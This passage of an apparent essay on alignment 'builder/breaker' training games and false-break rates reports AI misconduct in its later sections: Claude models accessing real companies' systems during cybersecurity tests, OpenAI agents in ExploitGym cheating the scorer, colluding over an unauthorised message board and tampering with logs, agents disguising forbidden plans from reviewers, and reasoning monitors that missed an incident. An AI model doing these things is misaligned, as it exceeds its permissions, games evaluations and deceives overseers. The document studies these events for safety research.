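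They also disagreed about whether a partly bad motive is enough to cause disaster. Turner thought that an agent can value several things, so caring about reward needn't stop it from caring about diamonds. Demski replied that this depends on how the agent combines its values. Suppose one value scores outcome A at 1 and outcome B at 2, and the other does the reverse. An agent that is 51% confident in the first value and maximises its expected score will always choose B, by 1.51 to 1.49. An agent that bargains between its values would flip a coin. Demski would prefer the second kind of agent but didn't see why reward training would produce it by default. Turner expected the agent to reject any plan that served only one of its motives, because the others would weigh against it.

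Two experienced researchers turned "reward training won't work" into narrower questions, which suggests that players can avoid the problem Turner describes. Part of the remaining disagreement also seems testable. Demski found Turner's conjecture reasonable for smaller networks but expected trouble as they grew. If he is right, repeating the experiment on progressively larger networks might show rewards increasingly strengthening a model of the training process. A flat trend would favour Turner, although Demski could still say that the effect would appear in even larger networks.

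### "Not guaranteed to work"

A commenter once told Wentworth that people seemed to reject ideas that weren't guaranteed to work, when they should be rejecting ideas that were guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, the field could accumulate many underdeveloped ideas that people abandoned as soon as someone found a possible failure.

Wentworth agreed that this would be a problem in principle but thought it mostly came from a confusion. A new domain always brings surprises, so a plan that fails whenever something surprising happens is going to fail. When a critic says that a plan fails in case X, the important claim is that the plan isn't robust to a broad class of failures that includes X, though this can sound like a demand for a guarantee. Newcomers often reply that X is unlikely without asking what else could go wrong for the same reason.

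A plan that has to survive ten independent surprises, with a 70% chance of surviving each, has a 2.8% chance of surviving them all. If the chance is 99% each time, the overall chance is about 90%. How pessimistic to be therefore depends largely on which kind of plan the Breaker's example reveals.

One example is sometimes enough to show that a plan is flawed. Langosco's oracle plan fails because it doesn't address dangerous AI that someone else builds. In the example, a rival lab builds a dangerous agent, but the plan would also fail if a government built a different kind of dangerous system.

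A harder case comes from another commenter, who accepted that rewarding an AI for making people smile is a terrible idea and will probably fail, but complained to Wentworth that nobody had clearly explained a mechanism that makes failure certain. A Breaker might answer that the AI could drug people, threaten them or paralyse their faces, all of which would produce smiles without making anyone happier. These examples reveal a real class of failures and show that smiles are a bad measure of what people want, but they don't show that the AI will pursue smiles. To show that, the Breaker needs a claim about how rewards shape an AI's motives, which is what Turner and Demski were arguing about. The commenter seems right that nobody has shown the idea is bound to fail, even if few people should spend their time on it.

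It also matters how long the Breaker had to look. If the first surprise the Breaker thinks of ruins the plan, many others probably will too. If the plan withstands ninety-nine surprises and fails on the hundredth, it may survive most of what actually happens. A game tree that records only successful breaks can't distinguish these cases. (An unaligned AI that is searching for the hole is an exception, because it may find the hundredth as well.)

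The class of failures also has to be one that some plan could withstand. "Something unexpected might happen" is true of every plan. A Breaker who says a proposal isn't robust should be able to describe a version that would be, even if it's too expensive to build.

Wentworth also argued that nobody in such an immature field will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or that it fails. He recommended dropping an idea that looks unlikely to work, perhaps leaving one or two people on it so that not everyone makes the same bet. This is sensible advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it is less useful to a trainee, who is still learning to judge which ideas look unlikely to work and loses little by spending another hour on a bad one.

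### Objections learned as facts

A commenter raised a problem with Wentworth's hope of getting newcomers through their early mistakes faster. If most alignment researchers believe something false, a newcomer might notice that it conflicts with something else, but she has less reason to investigate if she has already heard a plausible explanation for the conflict. The commenter thought the risk might be acceptable if enough smart researchers learned the field some other way, but expected the most talented students to compete for places in prestigious programmes. Wentworth referred the commenter to his earlier answer about peer groups and minimal feedback.

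Peer groups help with deference but not with objections that the whole group has read. An objection can also rest on an unstated premise. Turner had the impression that alignment researchers saw only two possibilities: either developers capture what they want in a criterion and get the AI to optimise it, or the AI ends up wanting something else and kills them. Anyone who believes this will see a flaw in the reward as a flaw in what the AI will want. Turner doesn't believe it, so the same flaw worries him less. A trainee who has only learned that AI systems can game any reward may have accepted the premise without noticing.

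Trainees can also remember that a plan was rejected but forget how likely it was to fail. Demski wrote that a plan relying on AI systems to seize their reward would be about as doomed as one relying on them not to. Turner asked whether the two failures were equally probable. Under a worst-case standard the answer doesn't matter, because either assumption could be false. But a trainee who remembers only that both plans were judged doomed can't tell which one deserves more work.

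### Convenient assumptions

People also make the opposite mistake of being too optimistic. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024) describes an exercise by Raymond Arnold (Raemon), who was testing a workshop on planning. He begins with Yudkowsky's complaint about people whose plans for AI depend on a questionable assumption. Some say that everyone is doomed if the assumption is false, so they might as well assume it's true. Others find reasons to think it isn't questionable.

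Arnold used Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules by pushing words around. People normally solve it by trying things out, but he asked players to write a complete plan for a level before moving, give a probability for each step, and aim to succeed on the first try. He suggested they make two or three guesses about how anything unfamiliar might work.

Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels without much difficulty before reaching a harder one. Each of the three decided that a hard level was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When it proved false, they tried a second assumption and then a third, with about the same confidence each time, although one researcher eventually lowered his estimate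 to 60%. All nine predictions across the three sessions were wrong.

If nine independent predictions each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of all nine being wrong would be about one in 50,000. These predictions weren't independent, since each person made three about the same level. But counting only each person's first prediction, the chance of all three being wrong is still 2.7%. The sample is tiny, but bad luck is not a very good explanation.

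A later group included more experienced people, several of them fairly pessimistic, and did better overall. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave about even odds on each of three attempts and failed all three, making kinds of errors they hadn't anticipated. Bob came away shaken and unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all. But three failures in a row at even odds happen one time in eight, so Bob's estimates may have been fine. A trainee could easily overreact in the same way after watching three proposals break.

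The exercise can't show that pessimism made the later group better, because its members also had more experience. Puzzle designers also make their levels counterintuitive on purpose, and players know that every level has a solution. As one commenter pointed out, the players therefore reasoned validly that if a level has a solution, and it would have none unless X were true, then X is true. They were mistaken about the second premise because they had searched for other solutions much less thoroughly than they thought. In alignment, the first premise, that a solution exists, isn't certain either.

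The players were therefore too optimistic about the plan in front of them and too pessimistic about finding another. Each time an assumption turned out to be false, the level still had a solution, so they had also been wrong to call it impossible without that assumption. A Breaker who says that no patch could work may be making the same mistake.

Another commenter suggested that the same results could be a reason to distrust arguments for doom, since these also depend on abstract reasoning about an unfamiliar domain. Others replied that the players had made a more specific mistake, becoming confident in an assumption because their plan needed it. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of plans, but it doesn't make any particular break correct. Arnold admitted to some confirmation bias, because his first reaction was that the results looked just like what Yudkowsky was complaining about.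 He later realised that they should also worry theorists who hope to solve the hard part of alignment on the first try.

Another commenter suggested testing both mistakes together by including unsolvable levels and asking players to write either a plan or a proof that no solution exists. A player who is good at doubting plans might be just as overconfident about impossibility.

In a reply to Arnold, Dmitry Vaintrob thought it was reasonable to be suspicious when people overrate their ability to plan backwards from a goal. He objected more to other writers' conclusion that alignment researchers should try harder to solve such puzzles in one go. He thought the obvious lesson was to avoid, if at all possible, having to get complicated things right on the first try. This supports Turner's preference for experiments, but Demski worries that with powerful AI it may not be possible to avoid having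 only one try.

### Discouragement under pessimistic mentors

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a dialogue about a small team that worked at MIRI from September 2022, loosely mentored by Nate Soares. Other team members added their own accounts. One of them, Peter Barnett, recalls that the team started by asking how various alignment plans break and how to get around the failures, which is close to a propose-and-break exercise. Later the team turned to the nature of goal-directed thinking.

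The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. According to Kwa, Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought they had misunderstood something or taken a mistaken approach. Kwa thinks this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". Kwa still disagreed with many of Soares's views and was too afraid to raise all of his disagreements, although he thought he could probably be convinced on about a third. The team also kept dropping research directions as intractable or irrelevant, and Kwa felt they learned very little from this. He thought the problems were too hard to practise on, and that someone learning a skill should probably succeed at least half the time.

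His colleagues had different experiences. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He found it especially valuable when Soares pointed out where their research was going wrong. Vivek Hebbar was still working on a direction that he said he wouldn't have found without Soares's mentorship. Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress and found the conversations uncomfortable, but he thought he had become much better at thinking about alignment.

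Gillen's description of his work may explain some of the difference. He started with a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. To fix this, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led to more problems and patches. Gillen never fixed all of them, but he came to understand why earlier researchers had worked on agents that reason about themselves. He noted that problems usually seemed small and easy to patch until he made a tiny, very concrete version. A team that drops a direction before building such a version has less to learn from the direction's failure.

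Barnett wrote that he could now more or less put on his "Nate-hat" and explain why a proposal would break. He was also trying to work out what he himself believed. Learning to produce objections before judging whether they are right may be a normal stage for a trainee, and it becomes a problem only if she never goes on to judge them.

Soares replied that the dialogue left out some context. He said he had been reluctant to invest much personal attention, so he and Hebbar had settled on occasional mentoring, a compromise that neither liked. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, he wrote that his conversations with the team had gone wrong because they caused him despair. He thought his trouble with Turner came from frustration instead. Turner had written in the same discussion that a conversation with Soares "punctured my excitement for doing alignment theory".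 Soares later offered his condolences, including for not having warned Turner about his communication style, and Turner appreciated them.

These accounts suggest that a pessimistic mentor can make people quieter or less enthusiastic, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone learned to reject ideas by reflex. Several of the complaints are about Soares's manner, and long conversations with a senior researcher are quite different from a game among peers. After the project, Kwa looked for work with better feedback, mainly in interpretability and AI control, and was excited by recent progress there. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he regretted that people were mostly discussing emotional damage when he had hoped to discuss questions like how new researchers can stop flailing around.

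His silence is still a warning for anyone running the exercise, because a Builder has to speak up when a break doesn't convince her. If she is afraid to, the others will probably take her silence for agreement.

Discouragement can even lead people to make convenient assumptions. A researcher whom MIRI had supported wrote that MIRI's extreme pessimism naturally makes people think that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed, so they might as well assume it's wrong. Yudkowsky complains about almost exactly this reasoning.

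### Telling discernment from reflex

A facilitator can't learn much from the number of proposals a trainee rejects, since most proposals probably deserve rejection. It is more useful to ask her when her objection would fail. If she says that an AI might come to care about its reward, she should be able to describe a case in which it wouldn't, such as Turner's example of an AI that learns to care about diamonds first. A trainee who answers by naming another danger may not understand her own objection.

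The tree contains some evidence of whether a group is learning reflexive pessimism. If a group of beginners hasn't reopened any branch after two sessions, they are probably treating every break as final. Later proposals may also contain parts whose only purpose is to avoid an earlier break. If the Builder can't say roughly how likely that break was, the group may be heading for Turner's contorted corner.

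Before each attack, players can also write down how likely they think the proposal is to survive. Someone who gives every proposal 5% will usually be right, but she isn't distinguishing between them. After a break, the Breaker can estimate the chance that nobody will find a good patch. If people keep finding patches for failures she called unfixable, she is making the same mistake as Arnold's players.

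Wentworth suggested watching how often newcomers switch projects or ideas, as a rough sign of whether they are changing their minds. But Kwa's team switched often, and he thought they learned little from it. It would help to ask the trainee what she now expects that she didn't expect before. Her answer should concern the proposal as it was written. If one break has made her give up on every related idea, as Bob nearly gave up on planning, she has gone well beyond what the break showed.

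Speed alone is a poor sign of whether a trainee understands a flaw or is objecting by reflex. A trainee who understands the human simulator may recognise it in a new proposal within seconds, but one who has only memorised the phrase will name it just as quickly. The facilitator can ask both to explain what the AI learns under that proposal and why training doesn't correct it.

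## Checking a break before believing it

The more often a Breaker would report a break in a proposal that works, the less a break from that Breaker should change anyone's mind.

Suppose trainees write 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are sound, meaning that they would do what their Builders claim. The Breaker comes up with a convincing break for 95% of the 900 unsound proposals (855), but also for 80% of the sound ones (80). So 80 of the 935 proposals with convincing breaks are sound, and a convincing break from this Breaker lowers the chance that a proposal is sound only from 10% to 8.6%.

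A discerning Breaker breaks the same 855 unsound proposals but only 20% of the sound ones. Then only 20 of the 875 broken proposals, or 2.3%, are sound, so a break is a good reason to move on.

The false-break rate is the share of sound proposals that a Breaker breaks. Each break multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by this rate divided by the share of unsound proposals that the Breaker breaks. This factor is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, for the indiscriminate Breaker and 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, for the discerning one. Halving the odds would take about four independent breaks from indiscriminate Breakers, and people who trained together probably don't find breaks independently.

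The Breaker's quality also affects how likely a surviving proposal is to be sound. With the indiscriminate Breaker, 20 sound and 45 unsound proposals survive, so a survivor has a 31% chance of being sound. With the discerning Breaker, 80 of the 125 survivors are sound, or 64%.

A group can't tell from its game tree whether its Breaker is discerning or indiscriminate. Out of 20 proposals, a discerning Breaker would break 17 or 18 and an indiscriminate one about 19.

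### Why the false-break rate is hard to measure

To measure the rate directly, a group would need proposals it knows to be sound, and nobody has these for highly capable AI. The rate also depends on the standard of proof, since hardly any whole plan is sound in the worst case.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with AI reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had AI agents write research papers and gave the drafts to another agent, which saw only the paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after many rounds of revision. Human experts also rejected both final papers, for many of the same reasons. But none of the drafts was good, so the researchers couldn't say whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

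Asking more experts whether a break is convincing doesn't necessarily help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It compares this with the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether without evidence, and physicists gave it up only when Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity forced them to. In alignment, the decisive experiment may be deploying a dangerous system and seeing what it does.

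False breaks are also less likely to be discovered than missed flaws. If a group wrongly approves a proposal, somebody may build it and find the mistake, but nobody builds a proposal the group wrongly dropped, so the break continues to look correct.

### Checks a group can run

A group can still learn something about its Breakers indirectly. Any check below without an author's name is this report's suggestion.

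Demski asks Builders to list their assumptions. The Breaker can do the same for the break by finishing the sentence "This only happens if...". For Langosco's oracle plan, the condition is that somebody else builds a dangerous agent. The group can then discuss how likely that is instead of how alarming the story sounds.

**Recording a probability.** In *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report*, Arnold describes four days of practice in making predictions about what people's plans depended on. He finds that the easiest things to predict are rarely the useful ones, and suggests asking what one would physically observe if a plan failed. He thinks most of the immediate benefit comes from answering that question, before anyone attaches a number. The numbers help people become calibrated over time, so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Two of the nine participants dropped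 out, and Arnold was unsure how far calibration in one domain carries over to another.

Kirgis and colleagues also used recorded predictions, surveying twelve of their coauthors before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Both papers failed, and the agents did take shortcuts. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents solved almost every technical problem they met. If the coauthors had written down only that AI agents can't do research, they would have seemed right and not learned where they were too pessimistic.

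**The Builder should defend the proposal at full strength.** Demski's rules let the Builder answer a break with an argument, but a Builder under attack may weaken the proposal instead. When reviewers criticised the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. One human expert observed that their hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agents discarded each one. If a Builder does this, the group breaks a weaker version of the proposal and may think it has broken the original. To prevent this, the Breaker can first describe the proposal in terms the Builder accepts, then help look for the best reply to the break. The group should record the break only after hearing that reply.

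A facilitator could plant arguments with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing questions for research on overseeing AI from tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and from finished research whose results the participants haven't seen. They also propose a contest in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them. The facilitator could use all three ideas with trainees, provided that some of the planted arguments are sound.

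Cryptography would be a good source of practice examples because it has proofs. A one-time pad encrypts a message by combining each letter with a random letter from a secret key as long as the message. If the users choose the key at random, keep it secret and use it only once, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length, even to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. A trainee who replies that a sufficiently intelligent eavesdropper would find a way to read it has proposed a false break. The facilitator can then change one detail so that the users send two messages with the same key. This version is flawed because an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted texts to cancel out the key. A trainee who rejects both versions probably isn't responding to the argument.

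A facilitator needs only a few sound arguments to notice an indiscriminate Breaker. If the judgments are independent, a trainee with an 80% chance of rejecting any given sound argument has about a 94% chance of rejecting at least three out of five. For a trainee with a 20% chance of rejecting each one, that figure is about 6%. The facilitator should mix in flawed arguments without saying how many, and count a flaw as found only if the trainee identifies the right one. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues mentioned the most damaging faults, but among so many minor ones that the agents gave them all similar weight.

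Some AI developers already test their own critics this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sabotage the company's work. They gave these and two benign versions to an auditor who didn't know which was which. Within two hours the auditor had identified all five, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model. An automated auditing agent on its own would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts individually.

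This is good evidence that the auditor could catch saboteurs that weren't trying to hide, but two benign models are too few to tell us much about false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic has since released a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, which makes it easier to test whether auditors miss flaws. Measuring false alarms takes a similar number of benign models.

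Results from planted arguments may not carry over to alignment. Arguments in cryptography are much cleaner, and a trainee who knows that some of the planted arguments are sound may be unusually careful. Still, someone who rejects four out of five valid proofs should be less sure when they think they have broken an alignment proposal.

Players can turn testable assumptions into experiments, as Turner wanted them to do before abandoning simple proposals. Anthropic had to do this with one of its own explanations. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had regularly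 written in their reasoning.

If that was the cause, evidence that they weren't in a simulation should have stopped the models. Researchers edited the transcript from one model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the internet was real, then ran the model again from that point. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in a way that justified continuing. The company also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs.

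In many breaks, a model does something bad because it has a particular belief or goal. A group with access to a model can change that supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. The result applies to the model they tested, and a more capable one may behave differently.

Demski recommends returning to unpromising branches when the others get stuck. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study never did. It had to design a method for noticing when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist, though it had 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question and reviewed the paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

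Players who break six proposals may wrongly conclude that the seventh will fail too. They can guard against this by writing beside each closed branch what finding would reopen it and a date to check for it.

### An old verdict on using AI to align AI

In 2022, Wentworth listed what he considered the usual bad ideas of newcomers to alignment. The most common was to train an AI to help align AI. The trained AI might interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in another AI's plan, or help people design an aligned system. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning proposed such an idea first. He called his impressions highly subjective and tentative.

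The list gave no break for the idea, so it isn't obvious what evidence would count against his verdict. One reader replied that the proposals weren't bad, but were whole research topics and not yet ideas for solving alignment. Another asked whether the problem was that the assisting AI might itself be unaligned.

The verdict could mean that AI systems won't be much use in alignment research, or that they may be useful but people won't be able to tell when their work is wrong. The evidence from experiments in 2026 is quite different for these two claims.

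In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a small model, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about half an hour, and saw how the model scored on three to five public benchmarks. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark score. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

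To see whether the improvements were real, the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also helped models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in automated audits designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

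The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

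The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It does show how much feedback matters. The people had all published on the problem they were given, yet on three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour, none of their ideas both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. They were working in roughly the same way as a Builder who never sees an experiment.

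The study may also be useful for planted tests. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they trained anything. Trainees could read some of these papers, try to break the methods, and then compare their breaks with the scores.

In an early follow-up, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 built roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

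Anthropic has a stake in such results, and most of the experiments used small models. But the results are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems are little use in alignment research. A group that closed this branch in 2022 because of that claim should reopen it.

The results on open-ended research are much less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference isn't simply due to a weaker model. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about language models' personas and the other about detecting changes in data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

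One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses much like the human authors'. But they chose poor data, gave up on their more ambitious ideas after weak tests and left more than half of their API budget unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

Only two papers were graded, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also say some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

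A newer and larger benchmark had similar results. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, ask agents to write follow-ups to fifteen recent papers, mainly in the computational and physical sciences. The agents receive the original paper, its code and data, and a direction its author suggested. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 submissions, of which only 21 met all the criteria for research integrity, such as reporting numbers that matched the recorded results. None of those 21 also met the criteria for completeness and scientific quality.

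The judge was another AI model, and a submission failed a stage if it failed any one of the criteria that counted. To know how much one can conclude about the agents from this result, one would want to see what share of good human papers the same judge would fail, which is again the false-break rate.

### Work that people cannot check

Chen and colleagues chose misbehaviour that benchmarks can measure, and contrasted it with problems such as ARC's, which is to get a model to report its latent knowledge. Their agents could improve because each attempt received a score, but nobody can score attempts at ARC's problem in the cases that matter.

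Bowkis and colleagues argue that this gap could be disastrous even if the AI researchers aren't trying to sabotage anything. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. Developers train the agents partly on human approval, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no human would make, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can see. Ten papers concluding that the next model is safe may all depend on the same false assumption. Developers could then deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing they had solved the problem.

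There is already some evidence that measurements can miss serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found in the cybersecurity incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports another case, in which the company's automated evaluations didn't detect severe misalignment in a model strongly inclined to take part in a simulated cyberattack. An agent could improve its score on such evaluations while leaving the same problems in place.

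Having one AI check another may not fix this either. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Wentworth's verdict looks wrong if it meant that AI can't contribute much to alignment research, but it still looks right if it meant that "train an AI to help" isn't yet a plan for making advanced AI safe. A Builder who proposes training an AI to help can now point to real successes on measurable problems, so the Breaker should attack the assumption that these successes will carry over to work that nobody can score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives another reason to attack that assumption. Systems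 trained on tasks with checkable answers may become better at improving AI capabilities than at alignment, so alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even while it speeds up.

### A break that later systems bore out

During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved much like the AI that manipulates its own feedback in Demski's break from *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it.

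In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were involved, running in separate environments but communicating through an unauthorised message board.

The match with Demski's break is close, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with Turner, whose claim was about early training. The agents' behaviour also doesn't show whether training had given them a lasting desire for high scores or they pursued the score only because of the task in front of them.

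One dramatic incident also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search the records of 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%, though the monitor may have missed some. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort, and the agents they studied tended to drop attractive claims that the experiments didn't support. A Breaker in 2022 would have been right to say that AI systems could try to manipulate their evaluations, but wrong to say that they always would.

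## What alignment training programmes have reported

Wentworth has made the boldest claim for this kind of training. In 2022 he estimated that newcomers to alignment take about five years to get from a bad first idea to plausibly useful work, and that his MATS programme that summer had saved its median participant about three of those years.

One reader told Wentworth that if this was true, expanding the programme must be worth more than his research. Wentworth still valued the research more. He thinks the field can't train people in large numbers until it has a paradigm, and that finding one is a technical problem. But he planned a larger programme for the next round.

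### One mentor's estimate

About a dozen people took part. Wentworth based the three-year figure on the projects they were proposing, which seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He called this a very tentative and subjective impression, and said he had very limited data for the five-year figure.

Before he worked on alignment, he spent about five years on related problems, which he thinks shortened his path by three or four years. By his estimates, one summer of training helped the median participant nearly as much as those five years helped him. This is possible, since the exercises aimed directly at things he had learned slowly, but one person's impression is weak evidence for such a large effect.

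Even if the participants did improve that much, the game tree was only one possible cause. Wentworth also credited the three days of "shoulder adviser" practice, the arguments within teams, and his general encouragement to change direction. *MATS Models* describes three-person teams in which each member had a set role, and these may have helped too. MATS also selects its participants, so they may have been ahead of typical newcomers when they arrived. There was no comparison group, and people who spend a summer thinking about alignment among talented peers would probably drop some of their first ideas without any exercises.

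Another problem is that Wentworth was the judge, and he had spent two days teaching the participants to predict his objections. Someone who can predict them can leave out the projects he would dislike, so her remaining ideas will seem better to him whether or not they are.

A dozen people would be enough for a rough check. Each would write a project proposal in the first week and another in the last, and judges who hadn't taught them would compare each pair without knowing which came first. If the programme made no difference, the later proposal would win in ten or more of the twelve pairs only about 2% of the time. The comparison could show that people had improved but not why. Finding out what the game tree contributed would require half the group to spend that time on something else, such as reading the rounds in ARC's report.

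### Counting changes of project

Wentworth suggested tracking how often newcomers switch projects, which is practical because anyone can count the changes without judging the work. He warned that the measure isn't very robust and would stop working if people started aiming for it.

His own programme came close to aiming for it, because he encouraged participants to move to new problems and strategies. Most did so several times, but they may have made some of those moves only because he advised it.

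The count of dropped projects also doesn't show whether a trainee can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose nine out of ten first projects are bad. A trainee who drops 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones will drop 82% of her projects on average, as will a trainee who drops each project with 82% probability regardless of its quality.

The experience of one reader of Wentworth's essay shows how ambiguous a switch can be. At a conference, somebody played "shoulder John", an imitation of Wentworth, with this reader, who also met Yudkowsky. The two conversations turned the reader away from their own ideas and towards studying the key problems in more depth. They concluded that what they had taken for ideas were really whole research topics. They may well have been right, but the count of switches would be the same if they had simply deferred to Yudkowsky and an imitation of Wentworth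 because both are well-known researchers.

It also counts every departure as progress. A newcomer who in 2022 gave up on training an AI to help with alignment would have scored well, but experiments by Chen and colleagues have since made it much less clear that everyone should have dropped the idea.

It would be more useful to record which flaw made someone leave a project and whether the next project has the same flaw. Suppose a trainee stops trying to train an AI that interprets other AI systems and starts training one that criticises their plans. She may still be assuming that people can tell when the AI she is training is wrong.

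### What participants say

The fullest account from a participant is *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by Rohan Subramani. He attended the later 2022 programme, so his account can't confirm or refute the three-year estimate. The programme met online four times a week for six weeks. The game tree took up only two of the 24 sessions, so even a large improvement over the six weeks would be little evidence of the game tree's effect.

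Subramani calls the programme a very good experience overall. His main reservation about the game tree was how much players already need to know. The day before, in a session on disagreements about alignment, he had noticed that he had few views of his own that he could recall quickly. For someone in this position, the game may test what they have read more than it trains them to find flaws.

He also names four exercises that he hadn't done as thoroughly as he wanted and might return to because they seemed most valuable: learning and explaining a piece of mathematics slightly beyond his grasp, turning an intuitive concept into a formal one, stating and proving an intuitive claim, and making plans to contribute to alignment. The tree isn't among them, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't value it most, because he says the list is incomplete.

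In reply, Wentworth admitted to a mistake that also affects how far his estimate applies to other groups. He had run the session on stating and proving claims before, with people selected in a different way, and the new group needed different things from it. Many of them defined a concept but never made a claim about it. If an exercise can fail because a new group has different needs, a result from a dozen people may not hold for another group.

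Another participant commented that they had struggled to finish the same exercises as Subramani. No one else from the programme seems to have published a critical account, but this is weak evidence that the others found it useful, because people who get little out of a programme seldom write about it at length.

A newcomer who entered the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest gives a more mixed account in a review under ARC's announcement of its report. This reviewer got most of the value from seeing the method in action, and also found that having to work out why a training method might produce the dishonest reporter helped them understand why alignment is difficult. But much of this came from reading rounds the authors had already played, which is a reason to compare playing the game with reading a good record of it.

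The report became a main topic of conversation among junior researchers in Berkeley, with weekend retreats devoted to it, and the reviewer was sympathetic to the argument that this made people's thinking less independent. Another of the reviewer's criticisms was that many people were unsure how the problem fitted into a larger plan. Some asked whether it was the whole of alignment, or how anyone would get the powerful predictor without already having lost control. Demski wants players to consider these questions before they settle on a part of the problem.

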